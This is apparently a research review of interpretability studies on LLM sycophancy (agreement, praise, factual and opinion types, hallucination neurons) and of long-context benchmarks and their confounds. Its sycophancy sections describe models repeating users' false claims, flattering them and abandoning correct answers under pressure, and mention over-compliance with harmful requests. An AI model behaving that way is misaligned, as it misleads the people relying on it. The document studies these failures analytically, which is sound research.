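Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, compared three behaviours. A model shows sycophantic agreement when it repeats a user's false claim, and genuine agreement when it repeats a true one. Sycophantic praise is an exaggerated compliment, such as calling a mathematics professor "brilliant" for asking about 18 − 12. Their nine datasets covered arithmetic, translations and simple facts. The team independently varied the truth of the user's claim and the presence of praise, and kept only questions that the model reliably answered correctly when the user made no claim.

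In Qwen3-30B, the directions for the two types of agreement were almost identical in the early layers (cosine of about 0.99) but nearly at right angles by layer 25 (about 0.07). The praise direction stayed nearly at right angles to both. Four other models, with 4 to 70 billion parameters, showed the same pattern.

The team then steered three of the models. The table gives the average change in the target behaviour across layers, in percentage points, with the largest change in either of the other behaviours in brackets.

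| Model | Sycophantic agreement | Genuine agreement | Praise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | 16.6 (1.0) | 8.7 (0.4) | 9.3 (0.4) |
| Qwen3-4B | 10.4 (1.5) | 4.1 (0.2) | 3.9 (0.0) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 7.1 (0.6) | 7.6 (2.2) | 38.8 (7.9) |

The separation of praise from agreement is the stronger result, although Llama is a partial exception. Steering Llama towards praise moved another behaviour by 7.9 points, which is more than steering it towards sycophantic agreement moved sycophantic agreement. The measure of praise was also artificial, because the model had to complete the phrase "you are" and a classifier judged the adjective. The test didn't count compliments in ordinary answers.

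The evidence that sycophantic and genuine agreement are separate is weaker. Before steering, the models accepted nearly every true claim and almost no false ones. The team then steered sycophantic agreement up and genuine agreement down. If a single mechanism controlled both, the first change should also have raised genuine agreement, and the second should also have lowered sycophantic agreement. But genuine agreement had almost no room to rise and sycophantic agreement had almost no room to fall, so the experiment could not have revealed a shared mechanism through these side effects.

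Steering had selective but small effects on a harder test with TruthfulQA questions, which left more room for the rates to change. Before steering, Qwen3-30B showed 49.8% sycophantic agreement and 6.2% genuine agreement. Steering along the sycophantic direction lowered sycophantic agreement by 4.5 points or raised it by 2.9, and changed genuine agreement by at most 0.2. Steering towards genuine agreement raised genuine agreement by 2.9 points and sycophantic agreement by 0.9.

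A model with one tendency to agree and a separate representation of truth could give much the same selective steering results as a model with two mechanisms for agreement. Suppose a model has one signal for whether it agrees with the user and another for whether its answer is true, each either 1 (yes) or −1 (no). Sycophantic agreement is then (1, −1) and genuine agreement (1, 1), while disagreeing is (−1, 1) if the model is right and (−1, −1) if it is wrong. Subtracting the average of the other three points from each type of agreement gives about (1.33, −1.33) and (1.33, 1.33), which are at right angles. Adding the first vector pushes the model towards agreement and towards falsehood. These pushes reinforce each other when the user is wrong and cancel out when the user is right, so only sycophantic agreement changes.

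### A different division of sycophancy

*Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn, 2026) divides agreement by subject. In factual sycophancy, a model corrects a false claim and then accepts it under pressure. In opinion sycophancy, it drops a neutral position and endorses the user's view. Vennemeyer and colleagues would count both as agreement, and the study didn't test praise, so it neither supports nor contradicts the split between agreement and praise.

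The team generated 3,000 conversations of each type. In each one, the user made a claim, a scripted assistant resisted it, and the user objected with a phrase such as "That's plain wrong." Gemma-3-12B and Llama-3.1-8B wrote the next reply, and GPT-5 labelled it. A human annotator agreed with 88 of 100 sampled labels. For each model and type, the team kept 500 sycophantic and 500 non-sycophantic conversations.

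They then trained probes (simple classifiers that read activations) on one type of sycophancy and tested them on the other, and did the same with steering vectors. Probe scores in the table are AUROC, the chance that a probe ranks a random sycophantic reply above a random non-sycophantic one, so random guessing scores 0.5. Each cell gives the result for factual sycophancy, then for opinion sycophancy.

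| Test | Gemma-3-12B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Probe trained on the same type | 0.98, 0.93 | 0.91, 0.92 |
| Probe trained on the other type | 0.87, 0.91 | 0.70, 0.61 |
| Change in rate, steering with the same type's vector | 68, 80 points | 22, 59 points |
| Change in rate, steering with the other type's vector | 64, 82 points | 11, 19 points |

The cosine between the two steering vectors was 0.84 in Gemma and −0.11 in Llama. Baez and colleagues conclude that Gemma represents the two types similarly, while Llama represents them more distinctly. But the probes may partly detect wording. A classifier given only the text of the replies scored 0.97 and 0.91 for Gemma, almost as well as the probes. If Gemma gives in with "You're absolutely right" whatever the subject, the shared direction may partly represent a stock apology.

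A probe that can tell two behaviours apart isn't evidence that they have separate mechanisms. In both models, a probe distinguished factual from opinion sycophancy almost perfectly, even though in Gemma a steering vector for one type worked just as well on the other. The probe may have detected only that the conversations were about different things.

The same caution applies to *Gotta Catch them all* (Jain, Yost and Abdullah, 2026), which used role descriptions to make Gemma-2-9B agree out of warmth, for approval or to avoid conflict. Probes separated the three styles perfectly, while LLM judges reading the replies identified the intended role only about 58% of the time. But the styles shared a main direction and relied on largely the same attention heads, the parts of a model that pass information between tokens. Removing the directions specific to a style changed the output by less than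 7%.

### Do hallucination and sycophancy share neurons?

Conversely, two failures with different names may share one mechanism. In *H-Neurons*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) looked for such a mechanism in individual neurons, the small units that make up much of each layer. They asked models trivia questions ten times each and kept 1,000 that a model always got right and 1,000 that it always got wrong. They then trained a classifier to predict the wrong answers from as few neurons as possible. In six models, fewer than 0.1% of the neurons were enough.

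The team multiplied the activity of these neurons by factors from 0 to 3 and tested four other behaviours: accepting false premises (such as that cats have feathers), following misleading passages, abandoning correct answers when challenged, and helping with harmful requests. All four generally increased with the neurons' activity. Gao and colleagues attribute this to "over-compliance", a tendency to satisfy a request at the expense of truth or safety. If they are right, researchers who treat invented facts and abandoned answers as unrelated failures are committing the jangle fallacy.

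The pattern had exceptions, such as Gemma-3-4B, where sycophancy rose and then fell as the neurons became more active. The test with misleading passages is also questionable, because the prompts asked the models to answer from the passage. If hallucination is judged against the supplied document, an answer that followed the passage would be faithful.

Later studies raise doubts about whether the neurons cause hallucination. *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?* (Vaddi and Vaddi, 2026) repeated the search in five models and six subject areas. The classifiers averaged an AUROC of 0.783 on the subject they were trained on but only 0.563 on other subjects. Switching the neurons off changed the hallucination rate by about 0.2 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. But the study counted every wrong answer as a hallucination, including a misjudged tone in financial news, so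 the neurons it found may reflect a much broader set of errors.

*Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (Cavus, Sabu and colleagues, 2026) found that detection worked well on two of three datasets. Of the 22 neurons selected in Gemma-3-4B, 19 correlated above 0.7 with neurons the classifier had not selected, so many others could have served equally well. Switching off the selected neurons lowered accuracy on trivia from 49.6% to 47.2%, while switching off random neurons from the same layers lowered it to 48.2%. If the selected neurons caused false answers, accuracy should arguably have risen. However, the scoring counted refusals as wrong, so the model may have declined to answer more often.

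Neither follow-up repeated the sycophancy test, so the evidence from *H-Neurons* that hallucination and sycophancy share a cause is suggestive but not yet directly replicated.

### Double dissociation and its limits

Baez and colleagues borrow their standard of evidence, the double dissociation, from research on brain injuries. If an injury impairs a patient's recognition of faces but not of objects, faces may just be harder to recognise. If another patient has the reverse problem, difficulty can't explain both cases, and the two abilities must depend on at least partly different processes. The equivalent in a language model is one intervention that changes praise but not agreement, and another that changes agreement but not praise. The steering results from Vennemeyer and colleagues broadly fit this pattern.

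A double dissociation doesn't rule out a common source. An early layer might produce a signal that the user wants approval, and later layers might turn that signal into agreement along one direction and praise along another. Steering either later direction wouldn't affect the other behaviour, but removing the early signal would reduce both. A single reward for pleasing users during training could also have created both directions.

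One mechanism can also serve several behaviours, not all of them failures. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) reports that in two models, vectors for general roles steered sycophancy about as well as vectors built for that purpose, even though they were not derived from sycophancy examples. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers removed weights (a model's adjustable values) chosen only for their role in sycophancy. The model became less sycophantic, even in cases well beyond the examples used to choose the weights. But it also became less likely to correct its own wrong answers when a credible source pointed to the right one. Removing random weights left general performance largely unchanged, so broad damage is an unlikely explanation.

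A vector also depends on the examples used to build it. In *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (2026), sycophancy datasets fell into two clusters, and probes trained on one cluster worked poorly on the other. Features that two vectors share can also be artefacts. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) found that vectors for an "evil" and a "hallucinating" character both aligned with a feature for elaborate dramatic prose. That overlap may come from asking a model to play a character.

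Mixing examples of two behaviours creates a further problem. In the graph-paper example, the average of the vectors for giving way and for praise is (1.5, 2), and steering with it increases both behaviours. A team that steers "sycophancy" with such a vector hasn't shown that sycophancy is a single mechanism.

### Does training against one failure reduce another?

Researchers can also train a model against one behaviour and measure another, as Cheng and colleagues did with validation and indirectness.

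*Less Sycophancy, Stronger Refusal?* (2026) tested whether a model that is less eager to please also refuses more harmful requests, as the over-compliance theory predicts. The researchers added a sycophancy-related vector to a model's activations during training, then removed it and measured sycophancy on 400 prompts and refusal on 296 harmful requests. Sycophancy rose or fell substantially depending on the sign of the vector, but refusal did not consistently change with it. This counts against a single strong tendency to comply. It doesn't rule out a weaker one, because developers usually train refusal of harmful requests separately, and that training could hide a shared cause.

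Mitigations sometimes carry over from one test to another. In *A Few Bad Neurons* (2026), adjusting a few selected neurons in two Gemma-2 models reduced sycophantic choices on four datasets. Three of the four came from Perez and colleagues' tests of stated opinions, so most of this transfer is between similar tests. A reduction on two very different tests would be stronger evidence of a common cause, provided the model could still accept a correct objection, because a model that had merely become more stubborn would also improve on both tests.

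### When should a difference in mechanism split a construct?

The main argument for splitting sycophancy into separate failures is practical. Jain and colleagues point out that two models with the same sycophancy score may fail for different reasons and need different remedies. In Llama, Baez and colleagues reduced both factual and opinion sycophancy further with separate steering vectors than with one combined vector. The lowest rates they could reach without too many unclear replies were 9% for factual and 7% for opinion sycophancy, compared with 11% and 14% with the combined vector.

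The argument against splitting a failure in two is that researchers may define it by its effects. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) treats sycophancy as a failure at the boundary between accommodating the user and respecting the evidence, and sorts replies into types only after they meet that definition. A patient who leaves a conversation with a false belief about a drug is equally misled whichever direction inside the model produced the reply.

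Splitting constructs by mechanism also makes models harder to compare. Factual and opinion sycophancy would be one construct in Gemma and two in Llama, so nobody could rank the two models on a common scale. There is also no obvious place to stop splitting, which was Hempel's objection to Bridgman. For example, the results from Vaddi and Vaddi could justify separate constructs for legal, financial and scientific hallucination.

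Whether to treat behaviours with different mechanisms as separate failures depends on the claim. If a paper claims only that chatbots mislead people by agreeing with them, it can combine several mechanisms under one name. If it claims that two studies found the same cause, or that a remedy for one behaviour will work on another, it has to distinguish the mechanisms. On the causal account of validity, researchers would also have to show that the mechanism explains why scores differ between models, which they can't do by steering a single model.

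Treating two behaviours as separate failures is justified when changing one leaves the other unchanged in several models and with vectors from several datasets, provided both had room to change. Praise and agreement come closest to meeting this standard, though only in open models well behind today's leading chatbots. Factual and opinion sycophancy don't meet it, because the result depends on the model.

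A shared mechanism isn't enough reason to merge two behaviours either. A model may use some of the same weights when it gives in to a mistaken user and when it accepts a correction from a reliable source, but a developer wants less of the first behaviour and more of the second.

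## Do long-context benchmarks find the same failure?

Papers on long inputs often cite four results together. Models make poor use of facts in the middle of an input, fail well before their advertised limit, miss evidence that shares no words with the question, and become less reliable as the input grows. All four are failures to use information in a long input, but the studies varied different things, and a model can have one of these weaknesses without another.

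### What each study changed

Nelson Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Lost in the Middle*, gave models a question with 10, 20 or 30 short Wikipedia passages, only one of which contained the answer, and varied only that passage's position. With 20 passages, OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo answered 75.8% of the questions correctly when the passage came first, 63.2% when it came last and 53.8% when it came tenth. It answered 56.1% correctly without any passages, so it did worse with the answer in the middle than with no passages at all.

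*RULER* (Hsieh et al., 2024) tested models on inputs from 4,000 to 128,000 tokens long. Its 13 mostly artificial tasks included finding planted facts ("needles"), tracing a chain of variables and listing the most common words. It defined a model's usable length as the longest at which its average score stayed above 85.6%, the score of an older model, Llama 2 7B, at 4,000 tokens. Developers advertised all 17 models as handling at least 32,000 tokens, but only about half scored above the threshold at that length. Because the threshold is fixed, a model that drops from 86% to 85% fails even though one that drops from 99% to 86% passes.

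In most needle tests, the question repeats words from the needle, so a model can find it by matching words. *NoLiMa* (Modarressi et al., 2025) removes this shortcut. For example, it hides a sentence saying that a character lives next to the Semper Opera House, then asks which character has been to Dresden. At 32,000 tokens, 11 of 13 models scored less than half their short-input scores. OpenAI's GPT-4o fell from 99.3% to 69.7%. The short inputs are an important control, since a model that doesn't know that the opera house is in Dresden would fail at any length.

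*Context Rot* (Hong, Troynikov and Huber, 2025), a report from the database company Chroma, tested 18 models on simple tasks as the input grew. It also varied how closely the needle resembled the question, how many misleading sentences were present, and whether the surrounding text was in its original order. Accuracy fell unevenly, and the report gives no single overall rate. Surprisingly, models found the needle more easily when the surrounding sentences were shuffled.

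| Study | Varied | Held fixed | Position of the evidence | Metric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Lost in the Middle* | Position of the evidence | Question, passages and length within each comparison | Reported separately | Share of replies containing the answer |
| *RULER* | Length and type of task | Settings of each task | Averaged | Average accuracy, and longest length above 85.6% |
| *NoLiMa* | Length, and shared words between question and evidence | The kind of fact to find | Averaged | Accuracy compared with the model's own short-input score |
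| *Context Rot* | Length, similarity, misleading sentences, order of the text | The task at each length | Mostly averaged | Mostly accuracy as scored by an LLM judge |

These differences get confused in later citations. *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PREDICATELONGBENCH* (Jain and Velingker, 2026) describes *NoLiMa*'s needles as sharing few words with the surrounding text, but Modarressi and colleagues set out to remove word overlap between the needle and the question.

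### Position and length are separate effects

The table below uses invented figures to show three models' accuracy, in percent, when the evidence is at the start, middle or end of a short or long input.

| Model | Short: start | Short: middle | Short: end | Long: start | Long: middle | Long: end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 60 | 90 | 90 | 60 | 90 |
| B | 90 | 90 | 90 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
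| C | 90 | 60 | 90 | 60 | 85 | 95 |

Model A does worse when the evidence is in the middle of the input, whatever the input's length, while Model B does worse on longer inputs, wherever the evidence is. A team that moves the evidence around at one length will find a failure only in A. A team that averages over positions and varies the length will find one only in B.

Model C's accuracy on facts at the start of the input drops 30 points when the input is long. The second team would also miss this problem, because C averages 80% at both lengths. Tests on short inputs alone couldn't distinguish C from A.

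### Why two correct studies can disagree about the middle

Real models can behave somewhat like C. *Positional Biases Shift as Inputs Approach Context Window Limits* (Veseli, Chibane and colleagues, 2025) examines why some studies find a middle deficit and others don't. Studies that found the deficit had mostly used inputs of up to about 6,000 tokens, while a study that didn't find it had used about 100,000. The team suspected that the deficit depends on the share of the context window that the input fills.

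They tested six open models with windows from 8,000 to 128,000 tokens. They placed a short relevant text at the start, middle or end of irrelevant text, and filled between 6% and 100% of each window. They calculated the size of the middle deficit like this:

deficit = (start − middle) + (end − middle), if both differences are positive; otherwise 0

In the invented table, A's deficit is 30 + 30 = 60 points at both lengths. C's deficit is also 60 points on short inputs, but it is zero on long ones because C's accuracy at the start drops below its accuracy in the middle.

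Averaged over the real models, the deficit was largest when the input filled roughly a quarter to two fifths of the window, and it shrank sharply beyond half. It shrank mainly because accuracy at the start fell to the level of the middle or below, while accuracy at the end held up. With a full window, Llama-3-70B did best on reasoning questions when the evidence was at the end and worst when it was at the start. An input of 6,000 tokens fills 75% of an 8,000-token window but about 5% of a 128,000-token one, so two teams could test different models with the same input and correctly report different results for the middle.

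The share of the window that an input fills can't be the whole explanation, though. Liu and colleagues' 20-passage inputs contained about 4,000 tokens, which filled nearly all of the standard GPT-3.5-Turbo's window but only about a quarter of the 16,000-token version's. The two versions still produced almost identical U-shaped curves. OpenAI may have been offering one underlying model with two different limits, in which case the advertised window isn't always the relevant one.

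Veseli and colleagues also asked whether position affects reasoning only because it affects how well models find the facts. Each item had a retrieval question, answered by a single sentence in the text, and a reasoning question, which required combining several sentences. When a model got the retrieval question right, it also got the reasoning question right 72% to 82% of the time, depending on the model, and position mattered much less. When it got the retrieval question wrong, the figure was 35% to 52%. They conclude that position affects reasoning largely by affecting retrieval.

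A bias towards one answer could produce some of the same pattern. All the questions are true-or-false, and in the published examples both questions in a pair have the same answer. A model that starts calling everything true will therefore get both right or both wrong, even if it never looks for the evidence. After a failed retrieval, guessing would give 50% on the reasoning questions, but four of the six models scored between 35% and 42%, which suggests that something made them get both questions wrong together.

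### What newer models still get wrong

Newer models handle simple lookups much better than GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4o did. *Facts as First Class Objects* (2026) reports no middle deficit in Claude, even with 97.5% of its context window full, when the questions asked for drug data identified by a unique combination of names. The paper suggests that such facts are easier to find than passages on a topic. An easy task can also hide a position effect, because when a model gets nearly everything right, its accuracy can't vary much by position.

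Harder tasks still show large drops. In *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) audited 11 long-context benchmarks and found that none varied the position of the evidence, the surrounding text and the length together for reasoning tasks. Many reasoning benchmarks use real documents, where the evidence is wherever the writer put it, so a low score could come from its position, the length of the document or the difficulty of the question.

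The team then varied all three factors. They put a school mathematics problem in the middle or at the end of 8,000, 32,000 or 64,000 tokens of other text, with 50 problems per condition. The other text was worked solutions to different problems, unanswered problems or ordinary prose. With 64,000 tokens of worked solutions, Xiaomi's MiMo-v2-Flash solved 96% of the problems at the end and 8% of those in the middle. With ordinary prose of the same length, its score was 2 percentage points higher for problems in the middle than for those at the end.

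Its successor, MiMo-V2.5-Pro, cut the 88-point drop to 32 points. Three other newer models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Kimi-K2.6 and GLM-5.1, stayed within 4 points of their accuracy at the end. But when the surrounding text consisted of unanswered problems, all four newer models lost 16 to 56 points in the middle, depending on the model and the length.

The models may have lost accuracy because they answered the wrong problem, rather than because they lost track of the right one. A model that sees hundreds of unanswered problems has to decide which one the user wants solved, and the last one is a natural guess. When the target problem was in the middle, 76% of the five older models' wrong answers matched the correct answer to a surrounding problem, compared with 22% when it was at the end. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that interference from competing questions might describe the failure better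 than sensitivity to position. They also didn't test the start of the input, so they can't tell whether models do worse specifically in the middle or simply favor the end, as Veseli and colleagues found in nearly full context windows.

Jain and Velingker kept the length at about 128,000 tokens and changed the text the model searched. The input was a list of about 26,000 random strings of letters, and the model had to find the only five consecutive strings in alphabetical order. In some versions they added eight decoys, each in alphabetical order except for one swapped pair. The table shows accuracy with reasoning effort set to high.

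| Version of the task | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| No decoys | 97% | 62% | 43% |
| Eight decoys scattered through the list | 1% | 0% | 2% |
| Eight decoys grouped around the target | 98% | 70% | 64% |

The last two rows have the same length and number of decoys, so neither can explain the difference. Grouping the decoys probably helps because a cluster of nearly sorted strings stands out and leads the model to the target. The number of strings to search also mattered. When the team used shorter strings, fitting 60,000 into the same number of tokens, GPT-5.4's accuracy fell from 92% to 10%. Both figures come from runs with a larger output limit.

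In the main experiment, models could write at most 16,000 tokens, and running out of them was the most common cause of failure. Raising the limit alone increased GPT-5.4's score from 62% to 92% on the version without decoys. Some of these scores therefore measure how quickly a model can search, not whether it can use the whole input. Scattered decoys also lowered scores much less when the words came from real documents, where Opus fell from 61% to 49% and GPT-5.4 stayed at 36%.

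Developers have since released stronger models than these three, but their announcements may not include the results needed for a comparison. Zhang and colleagues checked the main results tables for the four newer models in their study. All four tables included tests of coding and of agents that use a browser or a terminal, but none included a needle test, *RULER* or any of five other families of long-context benchmarks.

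### Do models rank alike on different long-context tasks?

If long-context failure were one weakness, models that were bad at one long-context task would usually be bad at the others. *HELMET* (Yen, Gao and colleagues, 2024) tested 59 models on seven kinds of task, with inputs of up to 128,000 tokens, and compared the rankings of 35 instruction-tuned models at the longest length.

None of the rank correlations between the original needle test and the application tasks exceeded 0.8. *RULER*'s average score correlated slightly better with those tasks, but always below 0.85. These figures are only upper limits, and a correlation just below 0.8 would still be fairly strong. Yen and colleagues say the needle test is a weak predictor partly because most models scored close to either 100% or zero on it.

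The published scores for 22 of the models at 128,000 tokens give a more detailed picture. The table shows rank correlations calculated from them.

| Pair of tasks | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Answering from retrieved passages, and answering questions about long documents | 0.86 |
| Finding planted facts, and answering from retrieved passages | 0.64 |
| Finding planted facts, and answering questions about long documents | 0.55 |
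| Finding planted facts, and learning a classification from examples | 0.23 |
| Learning a classification from examples, and summarizing | −0.26 |

Two kinds of question answering rank the models similarly. Learning from examples, where the model labels a new sentence after seeing thousands of labelled ones, produces a ranking that hardly agrees with the rest. The last correlation has a 95% interval from about −0.62 to 0.18, so it may be zero but is very unlikely to be strongly positive.

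A single model can change these correlations considerably. Claude 3.5 Sonnet came fifth at finding planted facts and last at answering questions about long documents. Without it, the correlation between those two tasks rises from 0.55 to 0.71. The high correlations may also partly reflect the models' general capability.

*MMLONGBENCH* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) tested 46 models that process both images and text, and found a similar lack of agreement between tasks. It concludes that performance on one task is a weak proxy for overall long-context ability. As the inputs to one model, InternVL3-8B, grew from 8,000 to 128,000 tokens, its accuracy at learning image categories from examples fell from 97.6% to 8.5%, while its summarization score rose from 22.2 to 40.8.

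The summarization score can rise with input length because Wang and colleagues cut each document to the chosen length, so a longer input contains more of the material that a good summary should cover. Yen and colleagues did the same, and the summarization score of GPT-4o's August 2024 version rose from 28.3 to 43.2 over the same range of lengths. In a needle test, by contrast, a longer input adds only text that the model doesn't need. Neither design can show whether length alone harms performance when nothing in the extra text competes with the evidence.

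### Two explanations of the middle deficit

Researchers also disagree about what causes the U-shaped curve that Liu and colleagues found. In a later paper also called *Lost in the Middle*, Salvatore, Wang and Zhang (2025) attribute it largely to what training requires of a model. They trained small models from scratch on lists of 64 items, using two tasks from human memory research. In free recall, the model has to repeat the whole list in any order. In running span, it has to repeat only the last one to seven items.

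Models trained on free recall remembered nearly everything and tended to begin with the first item. Models trained on running span favoured the end of the list. Two versions of GPT-2 trained on both tasks together showed U-shaped accuracy on the full list, with better recall at the two ends than in the middle. Llama-3.2 1B still recalled nearly everything after the same training, although it began its answers from both ends of the list.

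Architecture also mattered. In GPT-2 and most chatbots, each token can draw only on itself and the tokens before it, a restriction called causal masking. T5, whose encoder lets tokens draw on those both before and after them, showed no bias toward the start after training on free recall. The team also disrupted "attention sinks", places in a model where the first token receives a disproportionate share of attention. This removed the advantage of the first items but left performance on running span largely unaffected.

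Chowdhury (2026), in *Lost in the Middle at Birth*, argues that the U-shape exists before any training. His theory describes how strongly each input token influences the model's internal representation of the last token, from which it predicts the next word. In an untrained model with causal masking, each token's new representation is roughly the average of its own and all earlier ones. Suppose there are four tokens and two layers. The first token contributes to all four averages in the first layer, while the last contributes to only one. After the second layer, their shares of the influence on the last token are:

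52%, 27%, 15%, 6%

Real models also have residual connections, which carry part of each token's old representation forward unchanged. If each token keeps half of its old representation and takes half from the average, the shares become:

26%, 19%, 16%, 39%

The start and the end now have more influence than the middle. For a very long input and *H* layers, Chowdhury shows that without residual connections the influence at relative position *x*, where 0 is the start and 1 the end, is:

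influence(x) = (ln(1/x))^(H−1) / (H−1)!

A token's influence grows without limit towards the start and falls to zero at the end if there are at least two layers. Residual connections restore the last token's influence. In an untrained version of Qwen2-0.5B, a small model with 24 layers, the measured influence closely matched the theory (a rank correlation of 0.99). The strongest position had about 100 times the influence of the weakest before training and about 1,000 times afterwards.

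The two papers explain different curves. Salvatore and colleagues measured how often a model recalled an item. Chowdhury measured how much a small change at each position would alter the final representation, and explicitly doesn't claim that this influence measures retrieval accuracy. An untrained model has a U-shaped influence curve even though it can't retrieve anything.

The recall experiments also suggest that one curve needn't follow the other. GPT-2 and Llama have causal masking and residual connections, yet after training on free recall they remembered items from the whole list almost perfectly. On lists this short, at least, training can overcome whatever disadvantage the architecture creates. *Revealing the Learning Dynamics of Long-Context Continual Pre-training* (2026) reports something similar for much longer inputs, though it uses a third measure. As Tencent's Hunyuan-A13B received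 more training on long texts, it assigned much higher probability to correct answers whose evidence was in the middle. Chowdhury accepts that training might overcome the bias.

The two accounts agree that causal masking favours the start of an input, but they differ more about the end. Chowdhury attributes the advantage there to residual connections, while Salvatore and colleagues attribute it to training tasks that reward recent information. In Chowdhury's theory, the boost at the end applies only to the very last token, whereas the passages in Liu and colleagues' test were about 100 words long. In the trained Qwen2 model, the boost covered the last 10% to 15% of the input, so even under the architectural account, training must contribute to the effect.

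Neither paper explains why the start loses its advantage as the window fills. Chowdhury's formula predicts the same shape at every length because it depends only on relative position, and Salvatore and colleagues tested lists of only one length. Veseli and colleagues suggest that models may have learned the U-shape mainly from short texts, which make up much of their training data. To test this, researchers could train identical models on texts of different lengths and check whether the start loses its advantage at a different point in each.

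## Does the length of an input harm performance by itself?

Lengthening an input means adding text, and the content of that text may itself harm performance. To measure the effect of length alone, researchers need filler that does as little as possible besides take up space. Two recent papers used different filler and reached conclusions that look incompatible. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (Du, Tian and colleagues, 2025) reports large losses in performance, while *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* (Yinuo Liu, 2026) reports almost none.

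### Stretching short problems with filler

Du and colleagues split each problem into evidence and a question, then put up to 30,000 tokens of filler between them. In the simplest task, the evidence gave the values of 50 variables and the question asked for the sum of three. The other problems came from GSM8K, MMLU (multiple-choice questions on academic subjects) and HumanEval (short programming tasks). The filler was essays by the investor Paul Graham, whitespace, or masked text. The model can't attend to masked tokens, but they still count toward the positions of later tokens.

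In separate runs, the team asked two open models to recite the evidence and the question word for word. Llama-3.1-8B did this correctly for 97% of the MMLU problems, both without filler and with 30,000 tokens of essays as filler. But its accuracy in answering the same problems fell from 63.2% without the filler to 39.0% with it.

The table shows how many percentage points Llama lost with about 30,000 tokens of each filler.

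| Task | Essays | Whitespace between evidence and question | Whitespace before both | Masked text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of variables | 85.0 | 48.0 | 20.0 | 50.0 |
| GSM8K | 12.3 | 7.0 | 7.1 | 19.6 |
| MMLU | 24.2 | 20.2 | 19.4 | 21.1 |
| HumanEval | 47.6 | 31.7 | 18.3 | 50.0 |

Retrieval wasn't always perfect, despite the paper's title. With 30,000 tokens of essays, the recitation score fell by 17 points for Llama on the variables and by 28.9 points for Mistral-7B, the other open model, on MMLU. The separate runs also can't rule out that a model can recite a passage on request but fail to use it when solving the problem.

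The team tested three commercial models with whitespace only. The table gives the change in their scores, in percentage points, at 30,000 tokens.

| Model | Sum of variables | GSM8K | MMLU | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.0 | −7.0 | −1.0 | −3.1 |
| Claude 3.5 | – | −6.0 | −67.6 | −4.8 |
| Gemini 2.0 | 0.0 | +6.2 | −3.9 | −1.8 |

The missing figure is probably due to a copying error in the paper, where Claude's results for the variables are identical to its HumanEval results at every length. The published starting score of 90.2% fits HumanEval, which has 164 problems, since 148 correct answers would give that score. The other models' scores on the variables are all whole percentages. The paper also calls the model Claude 3.5 in the table and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in the text.

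Claude's loss on MMLU is also suspicious because its score fell from 82.2% to 14.6%, well below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. Claude may have declined to answer, or answered in a form that the scoring didn't recognise. Du and colleagues didn't run the recitation test on the commercial models, which sometimes refused to recite long inputs, so it isn't known whether retrieval was intact for these models.

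They also tried a remedy in which Mistral first recited the evidence, then solved the problem from a new prompt without the long input. With 26,250 tokens of essays, this raised Mistral's accuracy on GSM8K from 35.5% to 66.7%. But the new prompt removes both the essays and the length, so the improvement doesn't show which one had lowered accuracy.

### The same length with different text

Liu uses a simpler task. Each input contains a statement such as "The secret code of the river is 4821" and ends with a request for the code. The surrounding text is either neutral (random numbers, random words or one repeated sentence) or made up of competing statements that give secret codes for the river and other things. In a third condition, Liu masks the neutral text. The total length and the position of the evidence stay the same.

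The table gives the results for Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model, at about 32,000 tokens. The last column compares the probability the model gave the correct code with the probability it gave when there was no filler. It is calculated from the median losses. For neutral and masked text, these losses come from the inputs filled with random numbers.

| Surrounding text | Accuracy | Probability of the correct code, relative to a short input |
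|---|---|---|
| Neutral, visible | 0.96–0.99 | 99.6% |
| The same text, masked | 0.48–0.54 | 30% |
| Competing statements | 0.11–0.21 (from 8,000 to 32,000 tokens) | 0.9% |

Neutral text barely harmed performance even at this length. Three of the other four models also performed well with it, but only up to 4,000 tokens. The fourth, OLMo-2-1B, had already fallen to an accuracy of 0.91 at 2,048 tokens.

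The result for competing statements is harder to interpret because many of them contradict the evidence. At 32,000 tokens, about 50 other statements on average also gave a code for the river. Nothing in the text marks one code as correct, so a random choice among them would be right about 2% of the time. The low accuracy at these lengths therefore doesn't show that the model failed to find the evidence.

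Shorter inputs allow a fairer comparison because some of them happened to contain no contradiction. Up to 2,048 tokens, accuracy was 0.97 to 1.00 without a contradictory statement and 0.25 to 0.52 with at least one. Random guessing would be right half the time with two codes to choose from and a quarter of the time with four. Statements that only resembled the evidence reduced accuracy little. Liu acknowledges that their effect in longer inputs is unknown, because every input of 4,096 tokens or more contained a contradiction.

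### What attention mass can explain

Liu's explanation is that tokens compete for a fixed amount of attention. When a model reads the end of the question, each earlier token gets a score, and a formula called the softmax turns the scores into shares that add up to 1. If the evidence were a single token with score *s*, its share would be:

attention on the evidence = e^s / (e^s + the sum of e^(score) over all other tokens)

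Suppose the evidence scores 12, which adds e^12, or about 163,000, to the sum, and each filler token scores 0, which adds only 1. The evidence gets about 99% of the attention with 1,000 filler tokens and still gets 84% with 30,000. Adding four rivals that also score 12 to the 30,000 filler tokens cuts the evidence's share to 19%.

But the example also shows that added length can draw attention away from the evidence. If the filler tokens scored 4 instead of 0, each would count about 55 times as much, and 30,000 of them would leave the evidence with 9% of the attention. *The First Drop of Ink* (Gao, Chen and Huang, 2026) measured such scores in Llama-3.1-8B. On average, a token from a passage on the same topic as the question drew about as much attention as 340 tokens of a repeated filler sentence.

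Liu measured the share of attention that went to the evidence, called its attention mass, in the eight attention heads that focused most on the evidence in the short input. Across 126,473 trials with five models, a logarithmic measure of attention mass explained 35% to 58% of the variation in loss, depending on the model, while the logarithm of length explained 2% to 8%.

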